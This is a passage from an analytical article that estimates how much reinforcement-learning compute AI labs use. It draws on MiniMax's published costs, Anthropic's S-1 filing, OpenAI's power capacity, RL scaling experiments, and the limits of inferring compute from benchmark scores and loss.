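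The calculation includes reinforcement learning only as part of each model's total. Where Denain and Wu had a FLOP count for RL, its estimated cost depended on the assumed utilization, for which their main text and appendix give different ranges. The logarithmic midpoints of those ranges are 10% and about 3%, and using the lower one roughly triples the estimated cost of every RL stage.

### One budget with a known RL run inside it

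Such a ceiling can be very loose. MiniMax also published the cost of the RL run for its M1 model, which was $534,700. A ceiling based on the company's total R&D compute spending for the year would have been 260 times the actual cost. Counting only the share that Denain and Wu's estimate implies for final runs would have lowered it to 60 times the actual cost.

MiniMax also trained other models that year, so it spent more on RL than the cost of one run. Some of that RL would fall outside the final runs. A short run to test a new reward scheme counts as an experiment, and RL on a model that the company never releases counts as exploration. If researchers save the rollouts and use them to train the next model, the same work counts as generating synthetic data. The 77% of MiniMax's budget that didn't go to final runs could therefore contain more RL than the 23% that did.

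MiniMax's proportions may not apply to a frontier laboratory either. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

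### Anthropic's prospectus

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by the large American laboratories would provide better data. Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026. Until then, Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* had relied on reports in The Information for its breakdown of Anthropic's spending.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If free access cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, which is the most Anthropic could have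 spent on RL in those six months.

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Anthropic spent $1.31 billion on compute for everything except serving paying customers in the first half of that year, so it could not have spent billions on RL in those months. By 2026 it could have, but the accounts don't show whether it did.

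Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute among them. More detailed ordinary financial accounts might still not isolate RL. For example, a chip might spend an hour running Claude on programming problems. That hour counts as RL if Anthropic updates the model on the answers, data generation if it stores them for later fine-tuning, evaluation if it scores them to compare two versions of Claude, and internal use if an Anthropic engineer asked for the code. The chip does the same work at the same cost in each case, and accountants can record all four as R&D.

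Internal use of models may become a large part of R&D spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. As Claude does more of the research, more of the R&D budget pays for running it, so a rise in that budget becomes weaker evidence about training.

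Applying Denain and Wu's shares to Anthropic shows roughly how much uncertainty remains. If final runs took 9.6–22.6% of $5.93 billion, they cost $570 million to $1.34 billion. If RL made up 5–50% of that, it cost $28 million to $670 million. The highest RL estimate is 24 times the lowest, and neither percentage range comes from Anthropic.

Converting these dollars to FLOP requires more guesswork. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, in proportions not given in the filing. Prices also vary a lot. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and for Colossus 1, a data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, well above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for H800s. With prices from $1.50 to $5.70 and utilization from 5 to 20%, the $6.57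 billion ceiling corresponds to 2e26 to 3e27 FLOP.

Long-term contracts are even less informative about RL, because they specify suppliers and amounts of capacity but let Anthropic decide later what to run. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in the filing to roughly $800 billion, with payments running as late as 2036. Actual spending is also growing quickly, so a ceiling based on the first half of 2026 is already out of date for models trained since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

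### Ceilings from chips and power

Physical capacity gives a similar upper limit without relying on prices. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s by assuming a mix of Nvidia chip generations.

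Epoch AI reports that press accounts of OpenAI's spending are broadly consistent with the power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily during the year, it averaged about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, so the spending works out to a believable $1.74 per H100-equivalent per hour.

If OpenAI had used all of that capacity for RL throughout 2025, at 10% utilization, it would have completed about 3.3e27 FLOP. The chain of comparisons gives 6e24 FLOP for o3's RL if it starts from Erdil's figure, and 2.6e23 if it starts from DeepSeek's hours. The ceiling is more than 500 times the higher estimate, so it can't help choose between them and only rules out RL on a scale that nobody has proposed.

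Epoch AI is less sure about the other laboratories. It thinks Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, partly because an internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. It suggests 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. Epoch AI has since turned this work into a regularly maintained data tool, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, but it combines research, training and inference in one figure for each developer.

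Even the total compute Google has available for frontier models is hard to establish. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes outside customers' work and business use of Google's own Gemini models. The other half supports Google DeepMind, the division that trains Gemini, as well as products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half of the company's compute goes to DeepMind and to running its models, but it isn't confident that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

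## Experiments on how results grow with reinforcement-learning compute

A company's chips and budget limit how much RL compute it can have used, but knowing them isn't enough to work out what the compute achieves. Researchers who train their own models can measure its effect because they set the compute for each run and test the model along the way. Their runs are small by frontier standards, but they publish how much compute they used.

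### A curve with a ceiling

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with different RL recipes. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero on much slower chips.

Every 100 steps, they gave the model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, let it attempt each one 16 times, and recorded the pass rate, the fraction of attempts that were correct. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

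R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose R0 is 0.20, A is 0.60 and B is 2, close to the 2.01 that Khatri and colleagues fitted for their best recipe. The pass rate is then 0.40 at Cmid, 0.56 at three times Cmid and just under 0.60 at ten times Cmid. Going from three to ten times Cmid more than triples the compute but adds less than 0.04 to the pass rate, which is one reason it is hard to estimate compute from a score.

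Early results in a run predicted later ones well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, excluding roughly the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises almost linearly. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the full run levelled off near 0.65. For Llama 4 Scout, a Meta mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of one smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

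A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74.

These successful predictions extend only two to three times beyond the fitted data, whereas OpenAI's increase in compute from o1 to o3 was about tenfold. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve describes progress on familiar kinds of questions.

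### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues tested each change to the training recipe by adding it to a basic version of GRPO. They combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Change | Added to the basic recipe | Removed from the finished recipe |
|---|---|---|
| New loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower progress |
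| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model |
| Dropping problems whose attempts all earned the same reward | Higher ceiling | Little change in the ceiling |
| Dropping problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling | Little change in the ceiling |
| Generating rollouts continuously | Much faster progress, similar ceiling | Little change in the ceiling |
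| Different scaling of rewards | Almost no difference | Little change in the ceiling |

The two columns differ because several of the changes protect against the same instabilities. Once most are in place, removing one mainly slows training. The extra precision still helped Scout, so a change that looks unnecessary on one model may matter on another.

Larger batches, longer rollouts and larger models also raised the ceiling. Increasing the rollout limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a better final result. Scout passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used, but that comparison leaves out the compute Meta used to pre-train each model.

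What counts as faster progress depends on the unit used to measure compute. Generating rollouts continuously helps because fewer chips sit idle, so much of the benefit would disappear if the horizontal axis showed FLOP. The standard setup used 64 chips to generate text and 16 to update the model. If the model trained once on every token, each updating chip did about 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip.

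The longest run's compute is uncertain because its reported batch size could count either problems or attempts, the same ambiguity that caused an error in Epoch AI's early estimate for R1. Khatri and colleagues give the batch size as 2,048 "prompts", but elsewhere they describe the larger batches as about 2.5 times the usual 768 attempts, so the number probably counts attempts. In that case, the run's 7,400 steps produced 15 million attempts. At 14,000 tokens per attempt, that took about 1.4e22 FLOP, a little less than R1-Zero. If 2,048 was the number of problems, with 16 attempts at each, the total was 16 times as high.

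### Larger models and scarce problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at how the returns to RL depend on the size of the model. They used RL to train 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, starting from versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their results fit a power law:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

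L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, C is compute in FLOP and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level of error, and the learning efficiency k(N) determines how quickly errors fall as compute grows. If k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the error rate by about 21%. Efficiency rises with model size toward a limit, Kmax, and reaches half of Kmax at size N0.

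A formula fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. Efficiency rose only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters, and at low compute the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the larger one because it could train for more steps with the same number of FLOP. The formula also fit Meta's Llama 3 models, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at about 50% accuracy, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen.

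Under Tan and colleagues' formula, enough compute would eliminate all errors, whereas Khatri and colleagues' curve levels off. Both can fit the same run over a limited range, but the power-law forecasts described above failed, which is a good reason not to extend the formula far beyond Tan and colleagues' data.

Tan and colleagues also tested how often a developer can reuse problems. They kept the total amount of training the same but used smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly hurt performance, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting, which hurt performance on new problems.

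### Dividing compute within RL

A total for RL compute doesn't show how a developer divided it among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, varied this division while keeping the total roughly constant. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights frozen.

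The best runs of the 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of their FLOP on updates when simple rules scored the answers, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored each step of a solution.

Most of this difference follows from the compute needed per token. The smaller model needs 6 billion FLOP to generate a token and 18 billion to train on it, so updates take 75% of the total. If the larger judge reads every token, it adds 14 billion FLOP per token and the share for updates falls to 47%. This calculation is only approximate, since LoRA updates take less compute than full ones. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't mean a model trained with a judge needs less learning.

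The best run under each scoring method solved 69.8 to 71.4% of 500 test problems. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so these scores don't clearly favor any method. The best split also depended on the test. Final-answer accuracy was often highest with more updates, while an automated judge of the reasoning gave its highest scores to a middle setting.

The scoring method has a larger effect on estimates of RL compute. Estimating RL compute from the FLOP spent on updates alone requires multiplying that figure by 1.4 for the runs with rule-based scoring and by 2.3 for those with the process reward model.

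### The compute-optimal RL share

Khatri, Tan, Wilhelm and their co-authors all started with a finished base model, so their results can't show whether more pre-training would have been a better use of the compute. That depends on the compute-optimal RL share, which is the fraction of a fixed training budget that gives the best final model when spent on RL.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where it is practical to repeat the whole training process many times. They pre-trained models on human games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves that served as reasoning, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

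They ran RL on 36 pre-trained models in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with RL compute between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP. For the smallest size, the best runs spent 5% of their compute on RL when the total budget was small and 32% when it was large. Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to all 36 runs:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − 20)

L is now the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts the next token. The function f gives the expected score after 1e20 FLOP of RL, which rises as the loss falls. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, C_RL. This gain increases with the number of pre-training tokens, T, and more weakly with the number of parameters, N.

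When compute is split in the best way between pre-training and RL, one more FLOP raises the score by the same amount in either stage. Returns diminish in both stages, but in the chess experiments they diminished faster in pre-training as budgets grew, so the best share for RL rose.

Shen and colleagues used the formula to compare about 400 ways to split each compute budget for models of up to 2 billion parameters. At the budget where each model size first became the best choice, the best RL share was about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. Ignoring the small amount of fine-tuning, this means RL used 25% and 39% as much compute as pre-training.

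The upward trend is better supported than the exact percentages, because a fairly wide range of splits gave almost the same predicted score. The percentages also apply only to solving a puzzle in one attempt. When success meant solving it at least once in 16 attempts, RL did little for the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

Pre-training also affected the ceiling. Only the models with 20 million parameters trained long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with better pre-training. The ceiling A in Khatri and colleagues' curve therefore depends partly on pre-training.

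How much pre-training a model needs before RL is less clear. RL on weakly pre-trained chess models gave limited gains, but Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) found that RL worked on a language model very early in pre-training. On harder problems, the choice of pre-training data mattered more than model size. An earlier account of the experiments, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of text, a fifth of which was high-quality mathematics. If better-chosen text makes RL effective sooner, the best share of compute for RL could be higher than with ordinary text.

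### Why the chess result does not extend to 1e25 FLOP

The best share rose by 8 percentage points as model size grew about 14-fold, or 7 points per tenfold increase. Extending that trend to a model with 100 billion active parameters gives 43%, but this figure is unreliable for several reasons.

The largest budget in Shen and colleagues' calculation is 1e21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of 1e25. Their formula is already less accurate when extrapolated over a much smaller range. When they predicted each model size's scores from the other sizes, the typical error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes and 0.048 for the 680-million-parameter models, which are only 3.4 times as large as the next size down.

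The formula also adds the same amount to the score for every tenfold increase in RL compute, without limit. Shen and colleagues chose this form because most of their runs were too short to reach a ceiling. In a longer run, the S-shaped curve flattens and further RL adds little, so the best RL share could stop rising or fall unless the developer supplied harder tasks.

The benefits of pre-training also diminish faster in chess than in language. The gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as a power of the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.68 in chess and about 0.28 in well-known experiments on language. If pre-training remains useful for longer in language, the best RL share may be lower for the same budget. Unlike the chess models, language models also need knowledge of the world, and many of their tasks have answers that can't be checked exactly.

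Measuring compute in FLOP understates RL's share of machine time. At the utilization rates used earlier, 35% for pre-training and 10% for RL, RL that used 28% of the FLOP would take up 58% of the machine time. The gap was probably wider in the chess experiments. RL for a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on Nvidia's H200 for 2,000 steps, which implies utilization of around 1% even if every rollout had reached its maximum length. A laboratory with a limited number of chips would probably choose less RL than if it were optimizing for FLOP.

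Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. Lower pre-training loss again predicted better results after RL, and more pre-training tokens predicted faster improvement. But they used only one model size, so they couldn't test how the best share changes with scale. They describe the chess results as a guide to the structure of the problem and don't treat them as numerical predictions for language models.

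### Pope's case for equal costs

The chess calculation also leaves out the cost of serving the model to customers. In an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope argued that total cost is lowest when a laboratory spends roughly equal amounts on pre-training, RL and serving. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had noted in his question that a laboratory can spend more on training to bring a smaller model up to a given level of quality, and then save money because the smaller model is cheaper to serve.

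Pope starts from the rule of thumb that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. For example, x + 1/x is lowest at x = 1. The rule is exact only for certain curves. If the costs are a × x^p and b × x^(−q), the sum is lowest where p times the rising cost equals q times the falling cost. If q is half of p, the falling cost should be twice the rising one. Pope said proving the rule for AI models would require fitting the actual scaling laws.

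With N active parameters, his three costs are:

- pre-training: 6 × N × (pre-training tokens)
- RL: between 2 and 6 × N × (RL tokens) / e
- serving: 2 × N × (served tokens) / e

Pope took e, the efficiency of chips during generation relative to pre-training, to be about 30%. If pre-training, RL and serving customers have equal costs, the number of parameters cancels out. RL should use 30 to 90% as many tokens as pre-training, and customers should receive about 90% as many. Pope rounded this to roughly equal numbers of tokens for all three.

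He then guessed that a frontier model has about 100 billion active parameters and serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens. Patel, an investor in Pope's company, had heard an unconfirmed figure of 150 trillion pre-training tokens. The two figures are close, but their agreement is weak evidence because both are guesses. Taken at face value, they imply 9e25 FLOP for pre-training and about 2.7e25 FLOP for RL of equal cost.

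Patel suggested another split, with half the cost going to serving and a quarter each to pre-training and RL. Pope replied that this was equally valid. In both versions RL costs as much as pre-training, so the two use equal machine time. If RL ran at 30% of pre-training's efficiency, it would account for 23% of training FLOP, within the 20 to 28% range from chess. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since Shen and colleagues ignored both serving and machine time.

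The balance between RL and pre-training is the least supported part of the argument. The trade-off Patel described is between training and serving, so it doesn't explain why the two stages of training should use the same amount of compute. Pope relied on his rule of thumb for that, and he acknowledged that the labs know more than he does about whether extra RL or extra pre-training is more productive.

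The argument also assumes that a lab can predict demand. If a new model might be too weak to release, its expected serving costs are lower, which reduces the amount worth spending on training.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it spent roughly two to four times as much on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 as on final training runs, if other companies' proportions apply to its research budget. In Pope's two versions, training costs either the same as serving or twice as much. The result for Anthropic reverses if all research compute, including experiments, counts as a cost of training, because research, training and internal use together cost more than twice as much as serving.

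### From the best split to the actual one

Even a reliable figure for the best split between pre-training and RL wouldn't show how laboratories divide their compute. R1-Zero's RL used at most about 2% as much compute as V3's pre-training, far less than the chess results suggest is best. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter that covers AI and the chip industry, wrote that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pre-training and asked what was keeping them from spending more. If the best share was near 20%, laboratories were well below it, perhaps because they were still building the tasks and software needed for larger runs.

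The actual share could be higher than the chess figure because RL has to cover a range of tasks. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but helped only slightly with programming and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. If RL transfers this poorly at the frontier, each field needs its own RL training, while one pre-training run serves them all. If ten fields each justified RL equal to 5% of pre-training, the total would be 50% of pre-training. Transfer may be better when a model trains on several fields together. Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, and performance in both improved predictably.

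A shortage of tasks would limit RL, but reusing them helps considerably. If Khatri and colleagues' batch size refers to attempts, their longest run used each problem about 18 times on average, within the range that Tan and colleagues found safe. Reflection's pool for Beam had nearly a million tasks. Using each one 25 times, with 128 attempts per use and 20,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 5e25 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters, which is on the scale of a large pre-training run. If only a tenth of the pool stayed usefully difficult, the total would drop to 5e24.

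The best split of compute between pre-training and RL also depends on who trained the base model, as Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 showed. The chess calculation includes the full pre-training compute for every model, but a laboratory can reuse one base model for several releases. If it makes three releases, each with RL equal to 25% of pre-training, its total RL compute is 75% of its pre-training compute. Reusing reasoning from earlier models, as Microsoft AI did, can lower that ratio.

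## Inferring training compute from benchmark scores and loss

Khatri and colleagues chose the compute for each run and then measured the score, whereas outsiders can measure a closed model's score but don't know its compute. If scores rise along a predictable curve as compute increases, outsiders should be able to estimate the compute from the score. The longest run in those experiments supports this idea, since its first half closely predicted its second half. On such a curve, each score between the starting point and the ceiling corresponds to exactly one amount of RL compute.

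### Solving the curve for compute

Rearranging the S-shaped curve gives

C = Cmid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B)

As before, R is the score, R0 is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The fraction is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. When R is close to A, the denominator is close to zero, so a small error in A changes the estimate a lot.

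The table shows this for a hypothetical model with R0 = 0.20 and B = 1.5. Each entry is the RL compute as a multiple of Cmid.

| Score | Ceiling of 0.85 | Ceiling of 0.80 | Ceiling of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 14.5 |

The choice of ceiling hardly matters at a score of 0.40, but at 0.75 the highest compute estimate is almost five times the lowest, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which ceiling is right. The method works worst near the top of a test's range, which is where frontier models often score on well-known tests.

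Noise has a similar effect. With a ceiling of 0.80, a measured score that is 0.02 too low gives an estimate of 3.9 times Cmid instead of 4.9, and one that is 0.02 too high gives 7.1 times. Khatri and colleagues treat a difference of about 0.02 as noise. If the ceiling is 0.76, a measured score of 0.77 is above it and the formula has no solution. The estimate also depends on the steepness, B. With a ceiling of 0.80, it is 11 times Cmid if B is 1 and 3.3 times if B is 2.

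All of these answers are multiples of Cmid, which nobody outside the company knows for a closed model. Finding Cmid requires fitting the curve to a run whose compute is already known, but compute is what the method is supposed to estimate. Using a value from an open experiment is risky because Cmid changes with the model and the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute. Estimating Scout's RL compute at that score from the smaller model's curve would give a figure about six times too high.

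Two scores from the same run would at least give a ratio of compute, because Cmid cancels out. With a ceiling of 0.80, reaching 0.75 takes 7.9 times as much compute as reaching 0.40. The ratio still depends on A and B, and companies seldom publish scores from partway through a run.

Tan and colleagues' power law has no ceiling, but using it to infer compute from the error rate is no more reliable, because the result depends heavily on the law's exponent. If the error rate is proportional to C^(−k), where C is compute, halving it takes 2^(1/k) times as much compute, which is 1,024 times if k is 0.1 and about 100 times if k is 0.15.

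### Distillation

The formula attributes the whole gain over R0 to RL, but fine-tuning on worked reasoning can supply much of that gain with very little compute. For example, DeepSeek's R1, which first learned from samples of readable reasoning, scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME after 41,000 GPU-hours of training, compared with R1-Zero's 101,000. Estimating R1's training compute from R1-Zero's curve would therefore give more than 101,000 GPU-hours, about two and a half times the real figure.

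The error would be far larger for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the version of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning that went through RL. It first learned to imitate another model's reasoning, and its RL training then used fewer than 1% as many rollouts as R1-Zero's. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence of similar RL compute if either model learned by imitation, and closed developers rarely say whether theirs did.

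Distillation can also raise the starting point. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI note that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1, which it had built on the older V2.5. The released V3 therefore already had some reasoning ability, so the improvement from V3 to R1 would understate the effect of reasoning training.

### Longer answers

Extra compute at test time raises scores without further training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that this effect has changed since the first reasoning models. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from extra tokens at about the length of the longest reasoning in their RL training. Such a model, if trained on at most 100,000 tokens per attempt, would do no better with a budget of a million. Some newer models keep improving far beyond the lengths used in their training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

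He measures extrapolation from a threshold, N, set so that tasks using no more than N FLOP each account for 99% of the training compute. This keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the measure. The "ceiling" of extrapolation is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The "slope" is the ratio of the gains beyond N to the gains the earlier trend predicts. If that trend predicts 10 more points from a tenfold increase in compute and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5.

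A company could get a high score at a million tokens by training on rollouts of that length. It could also train on rollouts of 100,000 tokens and let the model extrapolate, which takes at most a tenth of the compute per attempt because attention uses more compute per token in longer texts. Outsiders can measure the score but can't tell which kind of training produced it. As Tillman points out, they also don't know how the training compute was spread across tasks.

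### Better data, better algorithms and a better base model

Improvements in training methods change the curve that relates compute to score. When Khatri and colleagues switched the final layer of the model to 32-bit arithmetic, the score ceiling of their basic recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. An outsider who knew only the old curve couldn't use it to estimate the compute behind a score of 0.58, because that score is above the old ceiling. Other changes made progress faster without moving the ceiling, and using the old curve after such changes overestimates compute. If xAI really made training six times as compute-efficient for Grok 4, someone using Grok 3's curve would have overestimated Grok 4's compute sixfold.

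Developers also claim large savings from choosing better data. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on roughly 15,000 H100s, while xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said the model was "punching way above its weight" and credited careful data selection. He was promoting a new product, and calculating compute from these chip counts would also require knowing how long the chips ran. But if he was even partly right, estimates of the model's training compute based on its benchmark score would be too high.

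A stronger base model can raise the ceiling, as it did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, and it also raises the starting score. In the hypothetical example with a ceiling of 0.80, raising the starting score, R0, from 0.20 to 0.50 lowers the estimated compute for a score of 0.75 from 4.9 to 2.9 times Cmid.

Outsiders often don't know which base model a company used. Ho and Berg compared o3 with GPT-4o but thought OpenAI could well have built o3 on GPT-4.1. In that case, part of the apparent gain from reasoning training would come from the newer base model.

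### Problems with the tests

Many benchmarks saturate within a few years, meaning that most models score near the maximum. A tenfold difference in compute may then not show in the scores. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes an attempt to find GPT-4's results on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite. Only one turned up, and it was for a later version of the model.

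Newer tests leave room for scores to rise, but older models often score near zero on them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Obsolete gives scores of 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65% for GPT-5. A score of 2.8% is too close to zero to place GPT-4 Turbo on a curve. Epoch AI got around this by comparing the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on different benchmarks, choosing the ones that mattered in each period, and found dramatic improvement both times. That is a sensible way to judge progress, but it gives no single curve that could be inverted to estimate compute for all three models.

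Contamination, where test questions or their answers get into the training data, makes a model look better than it is. If a model has memorized a tenth of a test and can solve 70% of the rest, it scores 73%. The extra three points raise the compute estimate by about a third if the ceiling is 80%, and by about two thirds if it is 76%.

The test harness, the software that runs the model during an evaluation, can have a larger effect. On a programming test, the harness determines which files the model sees, whether it can run the code and how often it can try again. In the hypothetical example with a ceiling of 0.80, a better harness that raised the score from 0.60 to 0.75 would triple the estimated training compute without any change to the model's weights.

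### Reasoning training as equivalent compute

In 2025, Ho and Berg asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed, without reasoning training, to score as well as o1. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, which is not an estimate of how much compute OpenAI used for RL.

They first fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built from. From the curve, they read how much pre-training compute would be needed to match the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the ordinary model's actual training compute to get the gain. Because they used a family with estimated compute, they avoided the problem of an unknown Cmid.

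On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its highest reasoning setting had a gain of roughly 9 relative to GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and for o1-preview, o3 and a lower setting of o1. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with added reasoning training. For both families, the results lay between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

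A tenfold gain means that reasoning training improved the model as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have, not that OpenAI used that much compute. In a note, Ho and Berg say the reasoning models in their study most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. If GPT-4o took 100 units, a tenfold gain is equivalent to another 900 units of pre-training, but by their estimate the reasoning training took fewer than 20. Treating the equivalent compute as real compute would overestimate the RL stage more than 45-fold. The 20% figure is itself an assumption, since the models' RL compute is unknown.

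Ho and Berg themselves raise the main objection, which is that reasoning models do better partly because they write longer answers, so some of the gain comes from test-time compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with "extended thinking" switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

Users can switch extended thinking on and off in the same Claude model, so its effect can be roughly separated from that of training. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally, so for a tenfold gain, each multiplied the equivalent compute by about 3.2. Training probably contributed less than this suggests, since the version without extended thinking also wrote longer answers. Anthropic described that version as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have had other improvements too.

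Another problem has the opposite effect, making the gain from reasoning look too small. Newer models in a family tend to have better pre-training methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute alone, so it rises too steeply and understates the extra pre-training needed for a given improvement in score. Ho and Berg also had few data points and could not rule out contamination.

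Ho and Berg's result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. At the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on a mock version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. GeoBench, in which the model has to work out where a photograph was taken, showed very little, so someone inferring RL compute from GeoBench alone might conclude that o1 had hardly any. The result is good evidence that reasoning training was a very efficient use of compute on some tests, but it can't be used to work out how much compute the training used.

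### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss avoids some of these problems. It needs no harness, it doesn't depend on how long the model thinks, and it can distinguish between models that all get full marks on a test. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Jakub Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability for the correct token, which is easier to interpret.

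| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
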